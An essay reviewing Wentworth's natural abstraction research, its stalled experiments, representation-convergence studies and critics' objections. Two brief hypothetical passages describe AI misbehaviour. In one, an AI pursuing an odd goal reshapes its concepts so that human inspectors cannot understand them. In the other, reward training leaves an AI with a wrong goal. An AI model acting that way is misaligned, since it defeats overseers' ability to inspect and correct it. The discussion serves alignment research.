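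Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that in April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by the middle of 2022, but according to *The Plan − 2022 Update*, that "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules, and basically failed. The game would have been a good test because people easily pick out moving patterns in the grid, and these human concepts could have been compared with the results.

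Another attempt, on a network that generates images, "worked quite well". Wentworth later explained that the network was a small one trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and that he counted it as a success if he could move any part of an image in any natural way. He also told Chan, Lang and Jenner that in the summer of 2022 he had run fairly simple checks on MNIST networks, probably including this one. Those checks concerned information at a distance rather than redundancy. He had not written up the Game of Life or image results at the time he reported them, so nobody else could check them.

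Wentworth had less time for experiments than he expected, partly because he accepted too many invitations to conferences and spent time training people. He was also usually waiting for the theory, because a computational experiment took him at most a couple of weeks and each round of theory took far longer. In his 2022 update, he acknowledged that fast theory and slow practice can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, though he thought the difference was still too small to worry about. When a reader reminded him of this two years later, he answered that putting the theory into practice had been about as hard as he expected.

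The image editor that Wentworth and Lorell worked on in late 2023 and early 2024 was much more ambitious. They took a standard image generator and tried to edit natural latents inside it. If these latents matched human concepts better than the units other researchers had edited, a user should be able to move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They wanted a product because its users would show them how well the theory worked. At every step they tried the easiest and crudest method, hoping it would either succeed or fail in an informative way. It did neither, and they came to consider the project a major mistake. Wentworth thought the results were about as good as the earlier ones on MNIST, but his standard was now much higher.

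The failure is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the experiment did not show whether the network lacked natural latents or the pair's crude methods missed them. The pair also hoped to build a fluid simulator that would find its own summary variables at each scale. This could have given a clearer answer, because engineers can measure a simulator's accuracy and how much computation it uses. By the end of 2024 that project had not produced anything notable, and the pair had started another with an image generator.

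### Whether to wait for the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. They thought interpretability researchers were already making progress, without any theory of abstraction, on whether different networks learn the same features.

Wentworth replied that experimenters are often not measuring what they think they are. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not necessarily in a form others could assess. The details he was still working out made it hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. He ran experiments when they could help him find the right answer, and was not trying to build a case that would satisfy critics. He thought academic incentives push researchers too far towards defensible results.

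This is a reasonable way for one person to choose what to work on next, but it gives outsiders very little to check. Wentworth has put the probability at 85% or more that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. Someone who had read all his published experiments could not arrive at that number.

Wentworth also thinks interpretability researchers are mistaken to focus on language models, because text already consists of human abstractions. A pattern linking the words "dog" and "human" inside a language model is a fact about words, and connecting it to actual dogs takes further work. An image network has to form its representation of dogs from pixels. Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that text is much cleaner than pixels and maps more naturally onto the concepts people use. Another had heard that interpretability methods often work better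 on large language models. A third thought that general laws about how networks learn should look the same whatever the subject matter.

These are good reasons to study language models for other purposes, but Wentworth has the better argument about testing his hypothesis. A language model could have picked up the concept of a dog from the people who wrote its training text, so finding the concept in the model is only weak evidence that a mind would arrive at it without them.

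### Convergence between networks

Chris Olah and colleagues stated an early version of the universality hypothesis in 2020. They had found a couple of simple features that recurred in several vision network designs, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and InceptionV3. The features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers suspected that features in general were universal, but did not yet know whether these examples were typical.

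The features that match across networks may not be typical. An edge detector is close to the best possible way to encode a small patch of an image, so it is unsurprising that different networks learn one. Networks also contain neurons that respond to odd combinations, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and these combinations differ from one network to another. Researchers are more likely to notice and report the features that match.

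*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Huh and three co-authors, makes the much broader claim that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks get larger, even when one network learns from images and another from text. The paper's explanation is that all the networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

To test such a claim, researchers need a way to compare different networks. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, but the lists from two networks may have different lengths and no units in common. So researchers give both networks the same items, or matched pairs such as a photograph and its caption, and compare how each network arranges them. A global measure such as Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all the items. A local measure such as mutual k-nearest neighbours finds the k items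 closest to each item in each network and calculates how much the two sets overlap.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that these scores can rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. Many global measures start from a table of correlations between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. If the networks are unrelated, each correlation should be zero, but with a limited number of items it will be slightly off. The measures square these errors, so positive and negative ones can't cancel. For n items and standardized, independent representations with d₁ and d₂ units, the expected total is

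d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1)

The effect is large for CKA. If two networks of width d produce only independent random noise for n items, a rough calculation gives an average score of about d/(n + d), on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With 1,000 items, the score is about 0.09 for networks of 100 units each, 0.5 for 1,000 units and 0.8 for 4,000. The neighbourhood measure does much better because the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared, and this doesn't depend on width. For ten neighbours among 1,000 items, it is about 0.01.

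The other cause is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. If the scores were independent, normally distributed noise, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the 12-layer networks and about 3.5 for the 48-layer ones. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but comparing deeper networks still gives more chances for a high score.

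Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one network's representations, so that its items no longer matched the other's, and recalculating the score. They repeated this many times to find what scores the same two networks get by chance. They set any real score below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to zero and rescaled the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. Where a study reports the best pair of layers, they also took the best pair after each shuffle.

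Correcting the scores can make an apparent trend disappear. Suppose two narrow networks have a similarity score of 0.20 and two wide ones have a score of 0.55, so similarity seems to nearly triple with size. If the thresholds from shuffling are 0.10 and 0.51, the corrected scores are about 0.11 and 0.08, and the wide networks are no more alike than the narrow ones.

On the real data, the correction also largely removed the trend in the global measures that Huh and his co-authors and others had reported. Networks still matched significantly in which items were close neighbours, even across images and text, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They presented it as a refinement of the earlier findings, not a refutation.

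The result supports Wentworth's warning about measurement, since researchers had mistaken an effect of network size for convergence. It also supports Chan, Lang and Jenner's demand for experiments, because others could find the mistake only after the measurements were published.

### Resemblance, human concepts and natural latents

Even a perfect measure of similarity would test only whether networks resemble one another. It would not show whether they share human concepts or whether what they share satisfies mediation and redundancy, which are separate claims that may each need their own evidence.

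Networks could resemble one another without sharing human concepts. For instance, two vision networks might both group photographs by compression artifacts that people rarely notice. The same photographs would be close together in both networks, but this similarity wouldn't help anyone find the concept of a tree in either one.

Two networks can also contain the same information and fail a test of resemblance. In the earlier example of the shared bit, Alice stores S and N₁, while Bob stores N₁ and a bit that records whether N₁ matches S. Each can work out everything the other knows. Using each person's two bits as coordinates places the four possible cases at the corners of a square, where each case has two near neighbours and one case diagonally opposite. The opposite case differs between Alice's square and Bob's, so each case has only one of its two neighbours in common, an overlap of 1/2.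 With k = 2 neighbours and n = 4 cases, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or 2/3. By this measure Alice and Bob are less alike than two unrelated networks, although Wentworth and Lorell's theory treats their latents as equivalent.

Comparisons between vision and language networks have some connection to natural latents. A trained vision network's representation is a function of the photograph, and a trained language network's is a function of the caption. Any feature on which the two match exactly can be calculated from either the photograph or the caption alone, so it is a redund over them. Comparing two vision networks given the same photograph doesn't test for this, because their inputs are identical.

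But by the same theory, this can establish little about the world. The caption depends on the scene only through what its writer noticed or already knew. Once that is fixed, the photograph and the caption are independent, so what the writer noticed or knew is a mediator. By Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem, a mediator determines every redund, so anything the two networks agree on exactly is something the writer had in mind. Their agreement is mild evidence that both networks share human concepts, but it can't show that they would have found those concepts without a person choosing what to describe.

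Neither Wentworth's collaborators nor anyone else appears to have published a measurement of both mediation and redundancy in separately trained networks. The literature on representations is very large, so someone may have measured something equivalent under another name. Kirchner's condensation scores come close, but they don't compare separately trained networks.

Such a measurement should be at least partly possible. With handwritten digits, for example, the two observables could be the left and right halves of each image, and the proposed latent could be which digit it is. The digit has about 3.3 bits of entropy if all ten are equally common. To test redundancy, a researcher could train a program to predict the digit from each half separately. The program's average error in bits is an upper bound on how uncertain the digit remains given that half. If the error were 0.3 bits for one half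 and 0.4 for the other, the digit would be redundant to within 0.4 bits.

The digit would still not be a natural latent, because the two halves also share the slant and thickness of the writing and so remain dependent once you know the digit. A better latent would include these, and a researcher could look for one inside a trained network. But mediation is harder to confirm than redundancy, because the researcher has to show that the left half doesn't help predict the right half any further once the latent is known. A program may fail to find such help only because it is too weak.

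### Training data made by people

The shuffling test rules out chance as an explanation for the neighbourhoods that pass it, but it can't distinguish networks that have found the structure of the world from networks that have learned from similar data.

In February 2026, a critic of the convergence hypotheses agreed that networks converge, and that we should expect them to, but argued that similar training data is the better explanation. People took the photographs in the training sets, usually choosing things they found interesting and framing them as people like to see them. Cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see. People also wrote the text, mostly about the same things. If a vision network and a language network both learn the concept of a car, they may have found what is common to the ways people photograph and describe cars. Most of the large datasets are also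 samples of the human internet, so they are not independent environments.

The critic suggests that three things draw networks towards the same representations: the physical scale of their data, its human origin, and biases that network designs share, such as a preference for simple and smooth solutions. If so, a network trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics, or on the large-scale structure of the universe, might develop concepts that have no counterpart in a network trained on photographs.

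The critic doubts that a capable network would form one unified picture even if it were trained on all of these datasets together. The combined data would still come from instruments people designed and places they chose to look. The theories that physicists use at different scales also do not always join smoothly. Where light focuses into a bright line, for example, ray theory predicts infinite intensity, while wave theory needs special methods to describe the pattern. So a network that learned about several scales might end up with a patchwork of concepts.

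Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, provide some evidence of how much the data can matter. They studied how a single network comes to represent a concept such as shape consistently. Subtracting the network's average representation of red circles from its average representation of red squares gives a direction for shape, and doing the same with blue circles and squares gives another. If the two directions are parallel, their cosine similarity, α, is 1, and the network represents shape in the same way whatever the colour.

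In a simple linear network, they could solve the whole course of training exactly. The final value is

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ is how strongly the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the outputs the network learns to produce. Suppose νₓ is 0.25. If someone labels the objects by shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α reaches 1. If someone gives the same objects labels that depend on particular combinations as strongly as on shape, ν_y is 1 and α reaches only about 0.33.

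This helps the critic's case only a little. Yang and colleagues measured consistency inside one network, not agreement between networks. They also found that the labels matter less and the inputs matter more in networks that use ReLU, a common nonlinear function. The inputs reflect both the physical world and the people who recorded it, so the two explanations are still hard to separate.

The critic's examples of alien networks are also weaker evidence against Wentworth than they seem. He claims that different minds converge when they model the same environment, and his theorems with Lorell require two agents to agree on the observables. A network trained only on galaxies is therefore not a counterexample just because it lacks the concept of a dog. A counterexample would be two capable networks that model the same system from data gathered in different ways, but divide it into different concepts.

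If the critic is right, alignment researchers may still find human concepts inside AI systems as long as companies train those systems mainly on human data. But the researchers would be relying on an industry practice that could change, rather than on a fact about the world.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train networks in a simulated world, as Wentworth had planned, but vary who gathers the data.

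In a hypothetical experiment, every gear in a gearbox is painted with bright and dull patches. One recorder films only the bright patches, while another places microphones at random, regardless of the paint. Researchers train several networks of different designs on each recorder's data, without labels. They then show all the networks the same new moments, each through its own kind of sensor, and compare the results using a measure corrected for chance.

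If the structure of the gearbox causes convergence, networks trained on different recordings should all represent the rotation speed, since every recording contains it, and they should disagree about paint. If convergence comes from shared habits of recording, networks trained by the same recorder should agree with each other much more than with networks trained by a different one. The researchers could also disconnect the gears so that each turns independently and there is no common speed. Any remaining agreement would have to come from the recorders, the separate gears, or the designs of the networks.

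The researchers would also know the true rotation speed, so they could measure mediation and redundancy directly instead of relying on resemblance. They could check how well each sensor reveals the speed, how much the sensors still have in common once the speed is known, and whether each network has learned the speed or something else.

A critic could still object that people designed the sensors and all the networks, and that a simulated gearbox would contain its programmer's physics. Using a real gearbox would address part of this objection, and using very different learning algorithms would address more of it. But even a clear success would support convergence only for rotation speed, which engineers already knew was the best summary of the system. It would leave open whether a network trained on uncaptioned footage from unattended cameras, with nobody choosing the view, would learn to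 distinguish a tree from the rest of the forest.

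## Readers who studied the work and were not persuaded

Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised Wentworth's theory in detail but also proved two of its theorems, and Harwood and Gillen tried to prove the conjecture after showing that its published proof failed. Other serious readers studied the work and decided not to build on it. Their reasons matter for how much the research depends on Wentworth. If they couldn't follow it, part of the theory may exist only in his head. If they followed it and found mistakes, outsiders can judge the work without him, though they may find less in it worth continuing. If they understood it and thought it unimportant, they would be unlikely to take it over however well he explained it.

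### Nate Soares and the finite number of windows

Nate Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, reports that he had independently developed much the same hope as Wentworth years earlier at MIRI. He wanted to understand abstraction well enough to shape the concepts that an alien mind learns, and he credits Wentworth with the further idea of recognising those concepts. This is good evidence that the question would have come up without Wentworth. Soares's own attempts had not worked, so he read Wentworth's to see whether they went further. He also spent a cross-country trip of about 36 hours questioning Wentworth. He concluded that Wentworth had good intuitions but that his technical ideas were "oversold and underwhelming".

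Soares's clearest example of a mistake is Wentworth's claim that a market is a better model of intelligence than a single agent because it never trades in circles but does pass up some certain gains. Suppose someone offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. A market of the two refuses, because Alice objects. If the next deal reverses their positions, Bob objects. By refusing both deals, each of them misses a gain of $2. Soares replied that two capable people would accept both deals and even things out between themselves. Even if they couldn't pay each other, they could agree to accept such deals before they knew whom each deal would favour. Each would then expect to gain $1 per deal.

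Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, but only after Soares replaced the abstract argument with an example involving two people and two deals. He later confirmed that Soares's written version of the exchange did not misrepresent him in any important way. So an outsider could find an error in Wentworth's thinking and convince him of it, although it took a long conversation.

The mathematics of abstraction was harder to assess. As in his pencil example, Wentworth thought that if you forgot a window's height, width and tint, you could work out their likely values from other windows, and that these properties make up the abstraction "window". Soares found the idea interesting but possibly circular, since you would already need the concept of a window to know which objects to look at.

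The theorem he examined most closely concerns an infinite list of random variables, X₁, X₂, and so on. Let F be the most general quantity that resampling one variable at a time never changes. Choose any function f of the variables that has finite entropy, and any sequence of distinct variables from the list. Once F is known, the information that f shares with the part of the sequence beyond the kth variable shrinks to zero as k increases:

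I(f(X); X_σ(k), X_σ(k+1), … | F(X)) → 0

Here σ gives the order of the variables in the sequence. Soares first offered a counterexample that repeated one variable. Wentworth answered that the variables must not repeat, which means the theorem requires infinitely many of them. Soares objected, "There are only finitely many windows!" A sequence of distinct windows drawn from a thousand must end by the thousandth, and the theorem is then trivially true because nothing is left.

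A theorem about infinite systems can still be useful if large finite systems come close to satisfying it. Soares constructed an example in which they don't, and Wentworth agreed that this could happen. Soares left his example as an exercise for readers, but a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, shows the problem. With finitely many flips, resampling eventually erases the bias, so F can only be a constant. Two flips then share about 0.08 bits of information given F, however many flips there are in total. With infinitely many flips, F includes the bias, and two flips share no information once the bias is known.

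Loose proofs bothered Soares less than the fact that Wentworth's theorem worked at infinity but was uninformative about every finite case. Wentworth claimed to follow a physicist's standards, but physicists often use equations that work in finite cases while mathematicians complain about what happens at infinity. Soares already knew how to identify energy as the right summary of an ideal gas, and he wanted to know how far the idea extends to messier systems.

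When Soares asked how the theorem led back to trees and windows, Wentworth referred him to the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which involves two easily confused quantities. Θ is the information that makes distant parts of a system independent, and G is a small summary of someone's observations that keeps everything relevant to Θ. Wentworth had interpreted the generalised theorem as showing that a small Θ is enough. Soares pointed out that it assumes G exists, which is most of what needs explaining.

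A lighthouse example shows why Θ and G differ. Suppose a lighthouse stands a known distance from a straight shore, at an unknown position along it, and flashes in random directions. Θ is a single number, the lighthouse's position. But the places where the flashes hit the shore follow a Cauchy distribution, and no summary of fixed size keeps all their information about that position, so you would have to record every flash. Wentworth conceded that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and that he had kept forgetting to distinguish the two quantities.

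Natural latents later removed the need for infinity. They deal with the missing G mostly by definition, since redundancy guarantees a summary wherever a natural latent exists. Allowing small errors also helps with the lighthouse, because after a thousand flashes the single best estimate of its position retains nearly all the information. But Soares had asked when and why such summaries exist, and the theorems mainly show what follows if one does.

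### How Wentworth presented his results

Soares was also exasperated by the way Wentworth described his mathematics. Wentworth made claims in plain English that seemed to be backed by theorems, but when Soares looked, the theorems were at best suggestive. He considered a more charitable interpretation, that Wentworth had some beliefs and some separate results that felt related to them. Wentworth read a draft and rejected that interpretation.

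One person who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two did not feel misled. Wentworth usually answered that he thought he was making progress but had nothing that would definitely convince anyone. Soares replied that he had heard similar caveats and still thought Wentworth oversold the results, partly because Wentworth did not understand their limits. Wentworth then explained that he and Soares had talked when his confidence in the mathematics was at a peak. He said he had "definitely underestimated" how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations, though he doubted that this accounted for the whole disagreement.

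Soares still cared about the problem when he stopped, and he didn't particularly doubt that the infinite theorem was true. He tried a little to repair it, disagreed with Wentworth about which methods might work, and gave up. Eleven months later a repaired version was still on his to-do list, and he said he would love to see one. His review is evidence that the research depended heavily on Wentworth at that time. Even with many hours of Wentworth's attention, a capable researcher who already cared about the question could not get a usable finite theorem from him, partly because Wentworth did not have one.

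Soares thought the community needed more people to reduce such claims to minimal examples, as he had done with Alice and Bob. Another reader was struck that informal results could go unexamined for months, and thought this would not happen in other fields with smart people. A third suspected that existing statistical work on dependent samples could extend the theorem, but said they had not read Wentworth's post.

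Soares also had a doubt that better proofs might not remove. He guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it used. Charlie Steiner had made a similar objection in 2022, that there are too many natural abstractions for naturalness alone to pick out the ones people mean.

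### Pressure and the observer

Martín Soto's *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024) records a conversation in which he asked Wentworth directly about goals. He suggested that people find pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it. He asked whether Wentworth had written anything on this, and Wentworth had not.

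Wentworth answered that pressure would still be natural for that person. Pressure, volume and temperature together summarise nearly all the information in a gas's earlier state that helps predict its state much later. The later state includes the position of each particle, so the same three numbers summarise whatever can be predicted about one particle's position. He allowed one exception, for someone who cares only about, say, the tenth most significant bit of that position, which can't be predicted better than by guessing and so needs no summary.

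Soto was still not satisfied, and asked why someone who wanted to locate a particular particle would track pressure, which reveals essentially nothing about where the particle is. Wentworth replied that observers can't choose which large-scale facts they track, because their instruments have limited precision and chaos makes the fine detail they do record useless. He said they can choose to discard more information, but they can't choose to predict the particle.

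Soto then restated the position. An observer's senses determine which distinctions it can make, and a natural abstraction is a good summary of what those distinctions reveal. Different senses could therefore produce different natural abstractions. Abstractions could also depend on goals if someone defined them as summaries for one particular question. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

The concession is compatible with the gas example in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, where the same summary serves all observers because none has perfect precision. But suppose a box contains two isotopes of argon. An observer whose instruments can tell them apart has a reason to track the amount of each, while an observer without such instruments could not use those amounts, and neither would be mistaken about the gas.

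Soto then asked why this didn't worry Wentworth. An AI might develop a goal about tiny molecular patterns and reshape its concepts to suit that goal, so that people inspecting the AI would no longer understand its concepts. Checking the concepts throughout training might help, unless it took a trillion checks.

In reply, Wentworth compared the situation to a game whose winning conditions you learn only near the end. Until then, it helps to gather resources, collect information and build general-purpose tools. A mind with goals of this kind benefits from learning many abstractions and from being able to pick up new ones when it needs them. He claimed that people have this ability, so they could learn basically any natural abstraction once they attended to it. The dangerous and useful kind of AI would have it too, and would probably already track the most widely relevant abstractions, including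 most general properties of humans.

Soto found this reasonable and added that as two intelligent agents extend their senses, the differences they started with should matter less. Human eyes can't see infrared light, for example, but people can build thermal cameras. He still wanted quantitative arguments, because the practical question is how much the agents converge. Wentworth's argument gives a reason for general minds to learn many of the same concepts, but it doesn't show that a person could find those concepts inside an AI in time to use them.

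Soto found a gap in the written theory rather than giving up on it. Wentworth could fill much of the gap in conversation, but until Soto published the exchange, other readers would have had to ask Wentworth or work out the answer themselves. Soto thought Sam Eisenstat might have raised the objection first, at a workshop.

### Love, humour and trees

In a long comment under *The Plan − 2025 Update*, one reader accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts that depend on how a particular mind is built. The reader's examples are much further from physics. They are love, humour and probably consciousness, which the reader thinks may be natural for people but much less so for an AI.

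An AI trained to predict people would need to learn something about what makes them laugh. The commenter's stronger point is that finding such a concept would not be enough. How people's values change as they learn and reflect also depends on how their minds work, so an AI that copied today's values might extend them quite differently. The commenter thinks researchers would have to specify the target indirectly, perhaps as what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. This concept is too complicated for an AI to learn unprompted, and it would be hard to direct the AI's search towards it.

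Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on the same principles as the brain, had earlier objected that the meaning of many nouns depends on the speaker. People call an addition "contamination", for example, only if they dislike it. Wentworth answered that you can say something harms an agent's goals without knowing what those goals are. This is enough to understand the word, but an AI told to promote human flourishing would need to know the goals. Wentworth agreed that nobody should simply aim an AI at the literal meaning of "human flourishing". He wanted to use the structure of language as evidence for a theory of abstraction.

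The commenter also thought Wentworth and Lorell had generalised too quickly from a few examples, and cited Francis Bacon's advice to move gradually from particular facts to general principles. Their early writing on natural latents seemed to lump together objects, such as one particular rigid body, and categories, such as "tree". The commenter later studied some formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning in language, and found this distinction was one of the first things taught.

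In the mathematics, a single object and a category differ mainly in the choice of observables. For one tree, X₁ and X₂ might be observations of it on different days, and the latent would include the shape of its trunk. For the category, they might be two different trees, and the latent would be whatever trees have in common. Covering both cases with one definition could be a strength, but it doesn't explain why people treat an object and a category so differently, which a theory of human concepts would have to do. In his exchange with Byrnes, Wentworth said he expected more complicated meanings to come from repeating simple operations, such as grouping the paths that groups of things follow. He had not yet shown this for a substantial part of a language.

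One of the readers who replied to the comment agreed with the criticism and went further, comparing the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy, because many separate ideas go into either. This reader estimated that at least 10,000 people had contributed about as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell had. The original commenter strongly disagreed, and ranked Wentworth third in the philosophy of alignment, behind MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The other reader was willing to consider 1,000 instead, but thought 100 very unlikely.

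The same reader doubted that anyone could redirect a mind's search even after finding the right concept. The reader's example was a person who will spend 50 years alone on an island and has been edited to work mainly on one problem in number theory. That person will eventually wonder why they are doing it, and an edit that stopped them from wondering might also remove the open-ended curiosity they need to solve the problem. Another reader replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, which suggests that their ability to plan is largely separate from their goals. The sceptic accepted this for about ten minutes of work but not for 50 years, then became somewhat more hopeful after a few more hours of thought. If the sceptic is right, even a complete theory of abstraction would be much less useful for alignment than Wentworth hopes.

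Soares found Wentworth hard to follow, but the original commenter praised Wentworth for expressing insights clearly. The commenter had stopped following the research in detail in the summer of 2024, and thought the theory was too simple and "probably basically useless". The commenter ended by asking for concrete plans or evidence that natural latents would help people direct an AI. Clearer proofs would not meet that request, but a working application might, and anyone could build one.

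## What the programme has not written down

Soto closed one gap in the written theory by publishing his conversation with Wentworth. Others may be harder to close, because Wentworth might rely on things he would struggle to explain even to someone who asked.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote about knowledge of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s and called it tacit. His slogan was "We can know more than we can tell." Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, for example, and an explanation wouldn't be enough to teach a beginner. The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists copy one another's equipment.

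### Copying a laser

As a student, Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser from a laboratory in Quebec. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he recalls that everyone who worked only from written articles ended up with something that looked like a laser but didn't work.

One reason was the length of the wire between the capacitor and the laser's top electrode. A longer wire has more inductance, which slows sudden changes in current. Visitors to a working laboratory could see a complicated metal frame that held the big capacitor close to the electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

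Once somebody had noticed the problem, a single sentence could have explained it. But Collins found that nobody built a working laser by learning from a go-between who had not built one, which suggests that builders needed more than a few missing facts. He compared learning to build the laser to learning a language, which takes contact with people who speak it.

Collins therefore distinguishes knowledge that people haven't passed on from knowledge that is hard to put into words. People may leave something out because they want to keep it secret, assume that readers know it, or haven't noticed that it matters. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) applied a fuller classification to measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the Russian results, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. Collins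 (2001) suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could help other scientists repeat such work. This addition would supply missing facts, but it would help much less with a skill that people learn by working together.

### Results known mainly from conversation

Several gaps in natural abstraction research exist only because someone has not written up what they know. For example, Wentworth described to Chan, Lang and Jenner a version of the Telephone Theorem that removes variables one at a time and needs no chain. They published a sketch of it in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, but Wentworth does not appear to have published a full version since.

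He did publish a different replacement, the Lightcone Theorem, which avoids infinite limits but still needs a graph of which variables affect one another directly. For example, in a row of variables where each depends directly only on its two neighbours, you redraw some of the variables in each round given their neighbours, but never two neighbours at once. An influence can therefore travel only one place per round. After ten rounds, each variable depends only on the starting values and on random draws at most ten places away. Two variables more than 20 places apart share none of those draws, so they are independent given the starting values. The same holds after T rounds for variables more than 2T places apart.

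Natural latents then removed the need for a graph as well. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth lists this among their main advantages and says they work with any probabilistic model. So a successor would probably lose little if the theorem were never published.

Newcomers have also had trouble finding out what to read. In his 2021 project update, Wentworth warned that he had not yet written a good explanation of some of the technical material. Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner recommended starting with *Public Static: What is Abstraction?*, which Wentworth wrote for readers new to his work, though it leaves out his later ideas. They suggested the AXRP interview as an alternative to reading the posts.

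Readers may misunderstand even a written explanation. In one passage of the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth explains why rewarding an AI for good behaviour might give it the wrong goal. Training makes the AI pursue one of its own concepts, which may later generalise differently from what the people giving the rewards intended. Lorell thought this passage especially prone to a "double illusion of transparency", in which writer and reader both wrongly believe that the reader has understood. Wentworth suggested that someone else write a clearer version.

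### Evidence that outsiders cannot examine

Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis was not necessarily "externally-legible", or easy for other people to examine. He used nearly the same phrase about an assumption he had come to doubt, that conserved quantities are small. So evidence that only he can assess has misled him at least once.

Much of this evidence probably comes from talking. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth reports that he and Lorell spend most of their time on theory and on discussing how it would apply to particular cases. They have also coded simple tests, which take days each. Besides the Game of Life, they tried ideas on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours, and on equations for chemicals that react as they spread. But talking through a tricky case was usually enough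 to show them what to change. Readers see few of the versions of the theory that were rejected in these conversations.

Wentworth does list four of the cases, all simulations of one rigid object. One represents the object as connected particles, and another as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is. A third switches to a new set of particles from time to time, and a fourth uses a grid whose cells move.

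A small calculation shows why these are good tests. Suppose a rod 10 cells long lies somewhere on a line of 1,000 cells, with all 991 positions equally likely. The rod's position has about 10 bits of entropy. If the observables are the locations of the rod's particles, any one of them determines the rod's position, and the position determines all of them, so the position is an exact natural latent. If the observables are the cells, the position still mediates perfectly, because it determines which cells the rod covers. But the rod covers a typical cell only about 1% of the time, so each cell gives less than 0.1 bits of information about the position, and redundancy fails badly even though the rod is the same.

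A researcher could avoid the failure by using the particles as variables, but would first have to recognise the rod as an object. A camera image is a grid of cells, so a system that learns from images has to start with the harder description. Wentworth answered the two-particle objection in the 2023 review by appealing to the local structure of physics, but that doesn't help here, since both descriptions of the rod are local. He and Lorell presumably chose these cases because they know about the difficulty. But the post doesn't explain what a good theory should find in each case, so an outsider could repeat the tests without knowing how to judge the results.

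### When to formalise

Wentworth begins his defence of informality with the harm that a precise but wrong definition can do. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he gives the example of a secure electronic device that might leak information by radio. An engineer could define "no leak" as zero correlation between the secret signal and the radio signal. But suppose the secret signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device broadcasts its square. The correlation is zero because the positive and negative values cancel, but an eavesdropper who receives 0 knows the secret exactly, and one who receives 1 can rule out 0. On average, the broadcast reveals 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. Requiring zero mutual information would have prevented this, and Wentworth wants definitions of concepts such as agency to be equally robust.

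Wentworth's general principle is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". The problem determines which concepts work, and researchers have to discover them. In one illustration, a manager divides a project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets, and has them consult each other only about things like office space. A widget tester then proposes paying someone to take all the rocks away. This doesn't affect office space, so the manager approves it without asking the rock team. Wentworth thinks that inexperienced theorists make this kind of mistake mainly through ad hoc mathematical definitions.

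Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he adds formality only when it is the right formality. He knew that the theory needed finite approximations but did not yet know the best way to handle them, so he wrote proof sketches only as precise as he expected the eventual theory to be. In his view, academic incentives encourage people to complete proofs with makeshift assumptions that match reality badly, and to prefer bulletproof experiments to informative ones. He was aiming for truth first, and could worry about defensible proofs once he had all the pieces. He wanted to explain what he thought he understood so that others could help, but he saw little point in making it easy to find mistakes in details he already expected to replace. He accepted part of the criticism and said that it is hard to be both precise and readable.

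Jenner agreed about academia and admitted that he had put things in his own papers only to make them defensible. But he thought more precision would also help Wentworth reach true and useful results faster. He thought researchers could be precise without getting stuck on the wrong question, and that people who avoid precision may think constantly about important problems without ever producing a usable result. He accepted that the right amount of precision varies from person to person, but guessed that Wentworth's style would work for very few people in the long run. He acknowledged that Wentworth had many details in his head that weren't in his posts. Jenner had not realised from those posts that Wentworth considered his proofs provisional. Most of the writing had given him the impression that much of the theory was finished.

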